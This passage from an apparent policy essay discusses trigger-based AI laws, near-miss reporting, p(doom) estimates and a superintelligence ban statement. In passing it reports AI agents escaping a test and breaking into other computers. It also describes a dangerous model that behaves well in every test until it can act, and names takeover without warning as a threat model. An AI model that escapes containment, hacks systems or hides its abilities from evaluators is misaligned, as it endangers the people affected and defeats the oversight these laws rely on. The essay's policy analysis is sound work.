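Hinton and Bengio signed a similar request on the day the Guardian interview appeared. Constantin reports that they and hundreds of other scientists asked for an international body that would decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities, and would keep a record of every failure. The record would include near misses that the three state laws leave out. The legislator in the example most needs to hear about these near misses because they can occur before a catastrophe.

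### Rules that tighten by themselves

If every piece of evidence leads to a new political fight, the law may change years after officials understand the danger. Lawmakers can have that fight earlier by passing a rule with a trigger. Such a law defines a danger sign, assigns someone to check for it, and sets a stricter rule that takes effect without another vote when the sign appears. The 2024 *Science* version of the paper that Hinton, Bengio and Russell co-wrote proposes something like this, with requirements that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

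If Congress had passed a law in 2025 suspending training at any company whose agents escaped a test and broke into someone else's computers, OpenAI would have had to stop training after the Hugging Face attack until a regulator let it resume. Instead, OpenAI decided when to resume.

People with very different estimates can support the same trigger. Someone who puts p(doom) at 0.01 percent expects that the sign will probably never appear and that the law will impose almost no burden, while someone at 50 percent expects the law to take effect soon. Huang came close to endorsing a trigger in the interview in which he attacked Hinton's number. If the AI companies say they cannot contain their experiments, he told Klein, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Dina adds that he supported outside safety auditors. Huang rejected the claim that competition forces companies to release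 untested products. He did not propose a law, but a legislator could write one from his remark, and it would be stricter than anything California, New York or Illinois has enacted.

Policies that take effect only when a warning sign appears have problems too. If a company must stop when a test finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason to test badly, so the government or an independent body should run the tests. Legislators may also choose the wrong sign. For example, a fixed threshold of computing power would miss more dangerous models as better training methods reduced the computing power needed to build them. False alarms would be expensive and would create pressure to repeal the law. Companies can weaken their own commitments more easily than legislators can repeal a law, as Anthropic did with its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

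The most serious problem is that the warning sign may never appear, because a dangerous model might behave well in every test until it could act. The legislator in the example should not rely on a trigger alone if warnings come in fewer than roughly 58 percent of dangerous cases.

The Statement on Superintelligence works in the opposite direction, from prohibition to permission. If the evidence were clear, a law that starts with disclosure and has a trigger could lead to the same policy. But if nobody finds a clear sign of danger or convincing proof of safety, companies may keep building under the trigger law but not under the Statement. Starting with disclosure is reasonable for cyberattacks, which will probably give many small warnings before a very large one. For a takeover that might come without warning, a scientist who puts the risk at 15 percent has a much stronger reason to start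 with the ban.
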